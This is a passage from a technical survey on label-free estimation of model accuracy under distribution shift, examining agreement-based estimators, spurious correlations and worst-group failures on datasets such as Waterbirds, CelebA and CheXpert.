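How the models differ matters in this theory too. The line appears when two models have different random first layers, whether or not they share their training data. It doesn't appear when they share the first layer and differ only in their data. This is loosely similar to the CLIP experiments, where training on different subsets failed and the copies also shared every layer but the last. None of this explains why deep networks agree as often as they do. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that earlier studies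 of agreement give no conditions under which independently trained models will agree, and tries to find some.

### Restoring the line, and reversing it

When agreement does not fall on a line, a tester may be able to make it do so by adapting the models. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network using the unlabelled target images as it classifies them. One such method, TENT, updates the layers that rescale the network's internal signals to make its predictions more certain. Kim and colleagues applied seven test-time adaptation methods to networks of more than 30 designs.

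On Camelyon17, TENT raised the $R^2$ of agreement from 0.15 to 0.97 and that of accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. The error of ALine-D fell from 13.5 points to 2.3. Baek and colleagues had measured an error of 5.5 points without adaptation, but with a different set of networks. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason for the improvement on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise. Before adaptation, the average features of each class in the source and target data had a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After adaptation, the similarity was 0.99, so the shift was almost a pure change of scale, as the theorem requires.

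Adaptation also helps other estimators. With TENT, ATC's error on Camelyon17 fell from 14.9 points to 3.0, so not all of the gain comes from restoring the line. But adaptation made little difference to ALine-D's accuracy on iWildCam, and its effect was less consistent in networks without batch normalization, a common type of rescaling layer. The estimate also applies only to the adapted network, so a tester who plans to deploy the original network learns little about it.

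Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that mislabelled data, combined with input features that are irrelevant to the class, can destroy the usual positive correlation between source and target accuracy or even reverse it. Spurious features can have the same effect when they overshadow the more complex features that do identify the class. If the correlation is reversed, a tester who chooses the model with the highest source accuracy will tend to pick one of the worst for the target data.

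## When models share the same mistake on a minority group

Agreement methods need models that make at least partly different mistakes. A spurious correlation makes that less likely. Two networks that have learned to use the background will both label a waterbird over land "landbird". Because they agree, an agreement-based estimator treats the picture like one they both got right.

### How shared mistakes raise agreement

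In a two-class task, two models agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates and $s$ the share of pictures that both get wrong. Subtracting both error rates from 1 removes the shared mistakes twice, so the share that both get right is $1 - e_1 - e_2 + s$. Adding the pictures that both get wrong gives

$$\mathrm{Agr} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2s.$$

A tester without labels can measure only the left-hand side. Suppose two models each get 40% of a minority group wrong. Their disagreement, and the accuracy a tester would infer from it, depend on how many mistakes they share:

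| Pictures both get wrong | Disagreement | Inferred accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (independent mistakes) | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 40% (identical mistakes) | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the shared mistakes into two parts. One is the overlap that independent mistakes would produce, and the other comes from the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' mistakes:

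$$s = e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

If both models have the same error rate $e$, combining the two formulas gives a disagreement of $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. This equals the error only if $\rho = (0.5-e)/(1-e)$, which is 0.47 for an error of 5%, 0.17 for an error of 40% and 0 for an error of 50%. So disagreement stays accurate only if the models' mistakes become less correlated as the pictures get harder. If the correlation is 0.47 everywhere, disagreement correctly gives an error of 5% on the majority but only 25% on a minority group where the true error is 40%. If both models rely on the background, the correlation would be higher on the minority group, making the estimate even lower.

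### Expected disagreement cannot exceed 50%

When the two models come from separate runs of the same training procedure, their expected disagreement on any set of pictures is also at most 50%. This is because two independent runs disagree on a picture with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that misclassify it, and this probability never exceeds 50%. If the models get most of a group wrong, their expected disagreement must therefore understate the error.

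The limit gets tighter as the models get worse. Because $2p(1-p)$ is a downward-bending curve, its average over a group is at most its value at the group's average error $e$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] \le 2e(1-e).$$

| Error on the group | Highest expected disagreement | Smallest underestimate of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| 75% | 37.5% | 37.5 points |
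| 90% | 18% | 72 points |

Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.1% on the blond men in CelebA. Two runs with that accuracy are expected to disagree on at most 48.4% of these images, so using their agreement to estimate accuracy would give 51.6% or more, which is at least 10 points too high.

The limit on disagreement applies to the average over pairs of runs, so a single pair could disagree more often by chance. With $K$ classes, the limit rises to $1 - 1/K$, or 90% for ten classes, because two wrong models can give different answers. ALine can produce accuracy estimates below 50% because it extends a line beyond the agreement rates it has measured. But if most networks are right on less than half of the target data while pairs of similar networks agree on more than half of it, accuracy and agreement can't follow the same line on that data.

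### Five hundred networks on each of six datasets

Liang and colleagues tested whether spurious correlations break agreement-on-the-line in practice. They fine-tuned 500 image networks on each of six datasets, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In three of the datasets, the label is correlated with an irrelevant attribute, and in the other three, one kind of image is rarer.

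| Dataset | Task | Majority; minority | Link with the label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors; outdoors | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water; land | 80% of each type on its usual background |
| Modified-CIFAR4 V1 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicles; animals | 90% of "air" pictures show planes, 90% of "land" pictures show horses |
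| Modified-CIFAR4 V2 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicles (90%); animals (10%) | None |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Photos (67%); cartoons (33%) | None |
| OfficeHome | 65 kinds of object | Product photos (83%); clip art (17%) | None |

Liang and colleagues define majority and minority by the attribute alone, so their minority in Waterbirds is all pictures with a land background, including landbirds, which networks nearly always classify correctly. Any excess of agreement over accuracy is therefore probably larger for waterbirds on land backgrounds than for their minority as a whole.

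When each network's minority accuracy was plotted against its majority accuracy, the points lay close to a single curve, which the paper calls a moon shape. The curve was strongly bent in the datasets with a spurious correlation, and along part of it, networks with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. The probit transform straightened the curve in the three datasets without a spurious correlation, consistent with earlier work on accuracy-on-the-line, but not in the other three.

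The curve appeared at each training length, and on Modified-CIFAR4 V1 it also appeared in networks trained from scratch. On MetaShift it persisted with group DRO and two other methods designed for distribution shift. Accuracies off the curve are possible. Choosing randomly between two networks' answers for each picture, and varying the odds, would give every combination of accuracies on the straight line between the two, yet the trained networks lay well away from such lines.

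In a controlled experiment, Liang and colleagues tied the bend to the spurious correlation. They built four training sets from the same four CIFAR-10 classes, each with 10,000 pictures, 5,000 per class, including 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the pairing of class and attribute changed. The stronger the correlation, the more the curve bent. This is good evidence that the correlation causes the bend, because neither the amount of data nor the size of the minority varied.

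Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It states that the accuracy gap between the two subpopulations is

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}0)}\;|\pi_1 - \pi_0|\;|\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{TNR}|,$$

where $Y$ is the label, $Z$ is 1 for the majority attribute, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of each class that have that attribute, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on the two classes. The gap grows with the strength of the correlation, $|\pi_1 - \pi_0|$, as in the experiment. But the proof assumes that, once the label is known, the picture carries no information about the attribute. A model would then be equally accurate on waterbirds over water and over land, whereas Kumar's network scored 93.6% and 57.3%. The theorem describes what happens when a model favors one class and the classes are unevenly spread over the backgrounds. It leaves out models that use the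 background itself.

Liang and colleagues then added agreement to their plots, using 500 randomly chosen pairs of networks per dataset. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation, but when there was one, agreement formed a separate curve above the accuracy curve in all three datasets. A tester who used agreement to predict accuracy would have overestimated it. Liang and colleagues attribute this to networks of all quality levels picking up the same spurious cue, so that their mistakes are no longer independent. They do not report the average size of the overestimate in percentage points.

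### Would the linearity check have given a warning?

Without target labels, a tester could have detected only one of the two problems in these datasets. Plotting the agreement points would have shown that they formed a curve. Baek and colleagues advise against trusting ALine when agreement has a low $R^2$, so a careful tester might have stopped there. The tester could not have seen the second problem, the gap between agreement and accuracy, because plotting accuracy requires target labels. Replacing ALine's straight line with a flexible curve would fit the agreement points better but still overestimate accuracy.

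The warning also depends on the target data and the networks. Half of the target pictures in Liang and colleagues' experiments came from the minority group. If only 5% did, going from complete agreement to complete disagreement on those pictures would change overall agreement by only 5 percentage points. Networks with similar source accuracies can also hide the bend, because they cover only a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight.

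It is even possible for agreement to form a perfect line while accuracy collapses. Suppose several networks all follow the background on the same half of the pictures. On the other half they look at the bird, and their mistakes there are independent. The background matches the bird in 95% of the source pictures and in none of the target pictures. For pairs of equally good networks, the results are:

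| Accuracy when looking at the bird | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source agreement | Target agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 40% | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 45% | 91% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 47.5% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Agreement is the same on source and target for every pair, including pairs of unequal networks, so the points lie on the diagonal and $R^2$ is 1. ALine would estimate the best network's target accuracy at 95%, twice the true figure. Checking agreement against labelled source data would not reveal the problem either, because disagreement there is 4.7%, close to the 5% error.

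Real networks are less uniform than this. If some classify a picture by its background while others classify it by the bird, they will disagree more often when the background is misleading, and the agreement points will move off the diagonal. The check is therefore most likely to fail when all the networks rely on the spurious cue in the same way.

Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, describe another case in which a good linear fit means little. They trained models to predict whether working US adults earned more than $50,000 a year. When the models received text embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a description of each person), many of them predicted the same class for everyone. Such a model's accuracy equals that class's share of the data. These collapsed models could inflate the linear correlation between source and target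 accuracy. Two models that always predict the same class also agree on every example, whatever the labels are.

### Failing subsets behind a good overall line

A straight line that fits a whole target set may not fit every part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched well-known benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. They then used an optimization procedure to select a subset of a given size that minimized the correlation between source accuracy and subset accuracy. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

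The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Target data | Target examples | Subset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in a new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
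| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models predicted whether a scan showed any of a set of medical conditions. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over the full target set but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected scans, which make up 77% of the set. For overall accuracy to rise while accuracy on the selected scans falls, accuracy on the remaining 23% must rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the selected scans. The correlation does not show how far accuracy fell on the selected scans, and a small but steady decline could produce −0.60.

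Because the procedure looks for negative correlations, some of those it finds could be due to chance. Salaudeen and colleagues give several pieces of evidence against this. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just the hardest or worst-labelled cases. The result also held when the models used to select the subsets differed in design from those used to test them, although the strength of the correlation changed. Of the selected X-rays, 68% came from patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% overall, while the share of scans without any finding hardly changed.

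Finding these subsets requires target labels. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried a search without labels, selecting the target examples least similar to the source data according to CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. Those subsets often had a positive correlation, sometimes a stronger one than random subsets. Selecting unfamiliar-looking examples is therefore not a reliable way to find where the line breaks down.

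Their published abstract concludes that a positive overall correlation "can be" the result of pooling different kinds of example. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that many popular benchmarks show accuracy-on-the-line because they lack the harmful change in a spurious correlation that they are supposed to test for. If that is right, ALine's good results on such benchmarks are weak evidence about minority groups.

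### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Sometimes source and target accuracy are negatively related across the whole target set. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset where agreement also failed Baek and colleagues' linearity check. They took ten networks that differed only in random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the retrained versions with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy.

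Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have missed the pattern. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar source accuracies and very different target accuracies. Using networks of many designs does not solve this, because different designs often learn similar things. The pattern became much clearer when the team trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features.

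They found inverse correlations between source and target accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, they trained networks with several standard methods and measured accuracy after every pass through the training data. The versions with the highest source accuracy generally did not have the highest target accuracy, either within one training run or across methods.

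Suppose we change the earlier example so that a network follows the background on some share of the pictures and correctly identifies the bird in 90% of the rest. As that share rises from 0 to 50% to 80%, source accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5% to 94%, because the background matches the bird in more than 90% of the source pictures. Accuracy on the minority groups falls from 90% to 45% to 18%. If two such networks follow the background on the same pictures, their agreement on the minority groups rises from 82% to 91% to 96%. The tester would see source accuracy and target agreement improve while accuracy on the minority groups fell.

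### A more different second model

The obvious remedy is to compare the model with one that makes different mistakes, but such a model is hard to get. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, studied why networks share mistakes, using 20 networks of the same design trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They summarized the activity in each network's last layer as 50 features and matched these across networks. The more pictures a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks with many features in common made many of the same mistakes. The number of shared mistakes varied more among pairs with few features in common. This relation also appeared in a set of more than 20 networks of different designs.

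Every picture has a background, and in training the background nearly always goes with the right label. If most networks learn the common features, changing the seed or the design is unlikely to produce a network that ignores the background.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter also found that agreement can exceed accuracy without any shift between training and test data. They sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures by how blue they were, split them into five equal parts and repeated the experiment on each part. Agreement was 5 to 10 points higher than accuracy, compared with about 5 points on the full dataset. In the part with the largest gap, the networks were right on 59% of the pictures and agreed on 69%. So even when the disagreement rate is close to the error rate on a whole dataset, it may not be close on a natural-looking part of it.

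Language models offer a much wider choice of second model, but their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models' scores were inflated because shared mistakes counted as correct.

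In a two-class task, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the important measure is how often both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 open-weight language models from five families on the task of judging whether claims were true. They used a linear classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, that share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

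The formula for shared mistakes shows why this helps so little. Correlation accounts for only part of the overlap, and a less accurate second model adds its own mistakes. In the earlier example with 40% error, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise disagreement from 31% to 36%. This would halve the underestimate only if the second model is at least as accurate as the first, which a tester can't confirm without labels.

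Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share a mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and the check gave guaranteed lower bounds of 2% to 11%.

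The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from unlabelled answers how common these cases are, because swapping which claim is true would leave every answer unchanged. A bird classifier that must choose exactly one of two classes can never accept both, so the check misses every mistake it shares with another such model.

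### A foundation model as an outside reference

A foundation model that has never seen the tester's training data is a more promising second model, because it cannot have learned the spurious correlation from that data. Suppose the tester takes its answers as the answer key. If the classifier has error $e_1$ and the reference has error $e_2$, the two-class formula gives

$$\text{disagreement} - e_1 = e_2 - 2s.$$

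The rate of shared mistakes $s$ is between 0 and $e_2$, so the estimate is off by at most the reference's error rate. If the reference is wrong on 5% of a minority group and the classifier on 40%, they disagree on between 35% and 45% of the group, however correlated their mistakes are. A highly accurate reference therefore doesn't need to make different mistakes from the classifier. But it has to be accurate on the minority group, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

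Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine a foundation model with the classifier under test instead of using it as the answer key directly. Their method, FRAP, uses CLIP or SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, and works as follows:

1. The foundation model assigns class probabilities to each unlabelled target picture, without any fine-tuning.
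2. The method chooses a temperature that brings these probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's own on the target data.
3. It averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the picture.
4. It scores each picture by how well the classifier's probabilities match this average.
5. As in ATC, it fits a threshold on labelled source data and takes the share of target pictures below it as the estimated error.

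Over 18 target sets, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the best earlier method, and 8.45 for ATC. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, its error was 2.14 points, while the earlier methods had errors of at least 7. But on handwritten digits it was off by 12.42 points, compared with 1.96 for DoC. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the foundation model handles the target data.

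It is unclear how much of the result comes from the foundation model's knowledge. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's answers with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly better than ATC. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that CLIP's knowledge of the pictures reduced the average error by only about 1.6 points. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an average error of 10.32 points, so the combined method does improve on using CLIP alone.

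None of the ten datasets behind these results tests a spurious correlation. The method could cause trouble there because the classifier sets the scale of the foundation model's confidence, and its own confidence gives it weight in the average. Suppose the classifier labels a waterbird over land "landbird" with confidence 0.95, while CLIP labels it "waterbird" with a rescaled confidence of 0.70. The weighted average still favors "landbird", at 0.67. The picture's score is 0.66, compared with 0.81 if CLIP had agreed with the classifier. The method counts this picture as an error only if the threshold is above 0.66, and the tester fits that threshold mostly on majority pictures.

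Salaudeen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether foundation models fail in the same places as trained classifiers. They tested vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, on their selected subsets without fine-tuning. Models that did better on the source data generally did better on the subsets too, with correlations of at least 0.62, so they did not show the reversal found in trained classifiers. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove robustness, since both sets of pictures may be equally new to these models, or the models may have seen both in training. A positive correlation also doesn't show that any of the models is accurate on the subset. A tester needs some labelled pictures of waterbirds over land to know how far to trust a foundation model as a reference for that group.

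## Ten estimators tested on the worst group

Yu and colleagues tested ten label-free estimators on worst groups in ODP-Bench, which covers 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. They call an estimator effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies is above 0.7. Several earlier papers compared only models of one design, and most of their correlations were above 0.95. Yu and colleagues compared models of different designs, which is harder and closer to the choice a tester faces.

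Previous sections described seven of the ten estimators. Of the other three, neighborhood invariance makes small changes to each picture and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. The dispersion score groups the target pictures by predicted class and measures how far the average features of each class lie from the overall average. Meta-distribution energy averages a quantity called energy, which is calculated from the model's raw outputs.

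The table gives the correlations for the three group datasets and for two datasets on which most estimators worked. CIFAR-10-C consists of small photographs with artificial corruptions. NICO++ shows 60 kinds of object in new surroundings, such as grass or water.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10-C | NICO++ | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
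| DoC | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 |
| COT | 0.980 | 0.844 | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 |
| COTT | 0.990 | 0.965 | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.797 | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 |
| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.149 | 0.463 | −0.472 |
| Agreement | 0.991 | 0.932 | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.818 | 0.929 | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 |
| Dispersion score | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.782 |
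| Meta-distribution energy | −0.832 | −0.777 | 0.037 | −0.350 | 0.535 |

Nine of the ten estimators were effective on each of the two easy datasets. The exception, meta-distribution energy, could still be useful if a tester reversed its sign. Its correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets, so a low score usually indicates a good model.

Only two of the 30 correlations on the three group datasets are above 0.7. DoC had a correlation of 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on the CheXpert chest X-rays, where a tester who relied on it would have tended to choose the worse models. The dispersion score reached 0.782 on CheXpert but only 0.475 on Waterbirds. New backgrounds alone cannot explain the low correlations, because ATC had a correlation of 0.970 on NICO++.

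### The explanation from overconfidence

Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimators fail because models are overconfident on some groups. In CelebA, standard training teaches a model to associate blond hair with women, so it labels many blond men "not blond" with high confidence. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that more confident predictions were more often wrong on CelebA's worst group. Li and colleagues similarly argue that, for shifts in general, bias in a model's predictions also biases any estimate based only on that model.

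To check the role of spurious correlations, Yu and colleagues ran five estimators on subpopulations without a strong spurious correlation, estimating accuracy on one of the seven kinds of object in PACS at a time. The average correlation of the five estimators ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the seven kinds. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures on group datasets.

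Having only one class in each worst-group set does not by itself explain why ATC, DoC, MaNo, agreement and neighborhood invariance ranked models poorly there. Each PACS subset also contains a single class, but these five estimators did as well on the subsets (0.73 on average) as on PACS as a whole (0.72). On the worst groups, they averaged 0.29 for Waterbirds, 0.28 for CelebA and −0.50 for CheXpert.

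The comparison with PACS is weaker evidence that the spurious correlation is the cause, because PACS differs from the group datasets in other ways too. With seven classes instead of two, a model's confidence can fall as low as 14%, and two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CelebA also belong to the less common class, which can bias the models toward the other class even without a misleading background. A closer comparison would run the same 30 bird classifiers on pictures of waterbirds over water, which belong to the same less common class as the worst group but have a background that matches their label.

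### An unclear group in the X-ray data

The spurious-correlation explanation fits CheXpert poorly, although the estimators did worst there. Yu and colleagues name race and sex as the spurious attributes. *Change is Hard* (2023), an earlier benchmark with training and validation sets of the same sizes, measured the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA and only 0.03 for CheXpert. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that 9.9% of the images of men and 10.2% of the images of women are labeled "No Finding", meaning that the patient isn't ill. A model could therefore learn almost nothing about illness from a patient's sex.

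About 90% of CheXpert images show some illness, so a model that leans towards "ill" will be right most of the time but will fail on healthy patients of either sex.

It is also unclear which patients the CheXpert target set contains. Yu and colleagues describe it as 661 images of patients who are "ill while female". But a test set of 33,419 images, the size in *Change is Hard*, should contain about 12,000 images of ill women, because women make up 41% of the collection and about 90% of them are ill. The group must be narrower, perhaps because it also specifies race. If each racial group has the same share of women, there should be about 640 images of ill Black women and 720 of healthy white women, so we can't tell from the size whether the group is ill or healthy.

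The accuracy figures suggest that healthy patients are the worst group, because a model trained on 90% ill patients will rarely do worst on the ill ones. The correlations for COT also suggest this.

### Target sets with only one class

COT labels the target pictures so that the class shares match the source data. Lu and colleagues designed it for shifts that leave these shares roughly unchanged, and their guarantee requires the source and target shares to be equal. In the earlier example of two completely certain bird classifiers, COT ranked the worse one first because every target picture showed a waterbird. Waterbirds make up 22% of the Waterbirds validation data and blond people 15% of the CelebA validation data, according to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024). In the target sets, both shares are 100%.

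COT's formula shows that the same thing should happen with less certain models. Suppose again that every target picture shows a waterbird, and let $c_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to "waterbird" for picture $i$. COT may give the label "waterbird" only to a share $\pi$ of the pictures, the share of waterbirds in the source data. The cheapest choice is the pictures with the highest $c_i$. If the model is almost certain about these, they contribute about $\pi$ to the estimated accuracy. Each of the others gets the label "landbird" and contributes $1 - c_i$, so that

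$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{COT}} \approx \pi + (1 - \bar{c}),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c_i$ over all the pictures. The estimate therefore falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct class.

Models that recognise more of the waterbirds usually have a higher $\bar{c}$, so COT should rank them almost exactly backwards. The correlations of −0.960 on Waterbirds and −0.922 on CelebA fit this prediction. This explanation is an inference from the formula, but Yu and colleagues also write that COT and COTT may fail because both methods assume that class shares change little. They add that comparing the two with other methods on data where the shares change more may be unfair.

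The same formula helps explain the puzzling CheXpert result. If the target group were ill patients, the correct class would have a source share of about 90%. COT would then have to label most of the pictures "ill", so a model that recognised more of these patients would generally get a higher estimate as long as its accuracy was below 90%. The actual correlation was −0.786, which fits better if the patients are healthy and their class has a source share of only 10%.

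Reversing COT's sign would make it a good estimator on a pure set of waterbirds, but only because it would rank the models by how readily they answer "waterbird" and every picture shows one. In a mixture, a model that labelled every picture "waterbird" could come out first.

#### When models get most of a group wrong

The other estimators have a different problem with these sets. In a two-class task, most of them measure some form of a model's confidence in its answers. If models get most of a group wrong, the most confident ones may be the least accurate on that group.

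Two equally accurate models that make independent mistakes agree least often when each is right on half of the group. Higher agreement therefore indicates higher accuracy when the models are above 50% accuracy, but lower accuracy when they are below it.

The results for DoC and agreement are consistent with this. With standard training, *Change is Hard* reports worst-group accuracies of 69.1% on Waterbirds, 57.6% on CelebA and 41.7% on CheXpert. The correlations fall in the same order, with values of 0.825, 0.369 and −0.752 for DoC and 0.473, 0.162 and −0.530 for agreement. The models in ODP-Bench may have done even worse on CheXpert, because *Change is Hard* selected its models by their accuracy on the worst class. Selecting by overall accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy on CheXpert that was, on average, 31 points below the best available choice.

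The dispersion score may have done well on CheXpert for the same reason. A model that labels every healthy patient "ill" puts all the images in one predicted class and scores zero, while a model that recognises some of them as healthy predicts two classes and gets a positive score. But a model that recognised every healthy patient would also score zero, because it too would predict only one class. A tester would therefore have to know already that the models were failing in order to interpret the score.

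This explanation is based on only three datasets and two estimators, and ATC, MaNo and neighborhood invariance do not follow the same order. Still, it shows that a negative correlation on the worst group can arise without any spurious correlation.

### Thirty models that may count as six

Each correlation on a group dataset comes from 30 models. Yu and colleagues used two network designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, each with three kinds of pretraining: standard training with class labels, MoCo, which learns without class labels, and CLIP. They trained five copies of each combination with different random seeds.

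An approximate 95% interval for a rank correlation $\rho$ from $n$ independent models is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right).$$

The 30 models are not independent, because five copies of the same network with the same pretraining will probably behave alike. In the extreme case, five copies provide only as much information as one model, so $n$ is 6. The formula is rough for so few models, but it shows roughly how wide the intervals could be.

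| Estimator and dataset | Correlation | Interval if $n = 30$ | Interval if $n = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, Waterbirds | 0.219 | −0.16 to 0.54 | −0.74 to 0.88 |
| ATC, CelebA | 0.392 | 0.03 to 0.67 | −0.64 to 0.92 |
| Agreement, CheXpert | −0.530 | −0.75 to −0.20 | −0.94 to 0.52 |
| DoC, Waterbirds | 0.825 | 0.65 to 0.92 | 0.01 to 0.98 |
| DoC, CheXpert | −0.752 | −0.88 to −0.53 | −0.97 to 0.19 |
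| COT, Waterbirds | −0.960 | −0.98 to −0.92 | −1.00 to −0.65 |

DoC's success on Waterbirds could therefore come from differences between a few kinds of pretraining. For example, if CLIP models were more accurate on waterbirds over land and also lost less confidence there, DoC would correctly rank them above the others even if it could not order models with the same pretraining.

The target sets are also small, with 642 images for Waterbirds, 180 for CelebA and 661 for CheXpert. At the accuracies in *Change is Hard*, the 95% margin of error for one model's accuracy on the group is about 3.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA and 3.8 on CheXpert. Comparing two models on the same images cancels only some of this error. If two CelebA models disagree on 18 of the 180 blond men, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 2.4 points. In *Change is Hard*, worst-group accuracy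 on CelebA had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across three seeds. The measured order of copies of a model that differ only in their seed may therefore be largely chance, and no estimator could be expected to predict their order on new images.

These uncertainties are too large to establish which of the ten estimators is best for minority groups. The reversed ranking by COT is a firm result, since the reversal was strong on all three datasets and follows from the method's formula. However, it reflects class shares and would occur even without a misleading cue.

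The evidence only partly supports the claim that group datasets are exceptionally hard. Yu and colleagues order their 29 datasets by the average correlation of the estimators, and the three group datasets come last. But that average includes COT and COTT, which a one-class target set puts at a severe disadvantage, and it counts the usual negative sign of meta-distribution energy as a failure. Leaving out COT and COTT and reversing the sign of meta-distribution energy raises the average from 0.06 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and from 0.04 to 0.36 on CelebA. Waterbirds then ranks fifth from the bottom and CelebA tenth from the bottom. The average for CheXpert hardly changes, at −0.24, and remains the lowest.

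Estimators that did well on other shifts did not necessarily do well on these groups. ATC, COTT and agreement all scored above 0.93 on both easy datasets, but none of them exceeded 0.5 on any of the three groups. Good results on corrupted or newly collected photographs would therefore have given a tester little reason to trust an estimator on waterbirds over land.

### Estimating accuracy on ill and healthy patients

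The correlations in ODP-Bench do not show how many points the estimates are off. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) measured this for chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained each network to detect one of three conditions, using images from one of three collections, then estimated its performance on the other two without labels.

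Their study estimates recall and specificity as well as overall accuracy. Recall is the share of ill patients that the model labels "ill", and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it labels "healthy". These are the model's accuracies on the two classes, so they are closer to worst-group accuracy than an overall figure is.

For this purpose, Flühmann and colleagues extended ATC and DoC. The new versions treat the two kinds of prediction separately. For ATC, the steps are:

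1. Among the source images that the model labels "ill", find the confidence threshold that leaves the correct share of predictions above it. Do the same for the images it labels "healthy".
2. Apply each threshold to the matching target predictions to estimate what share of them are right.
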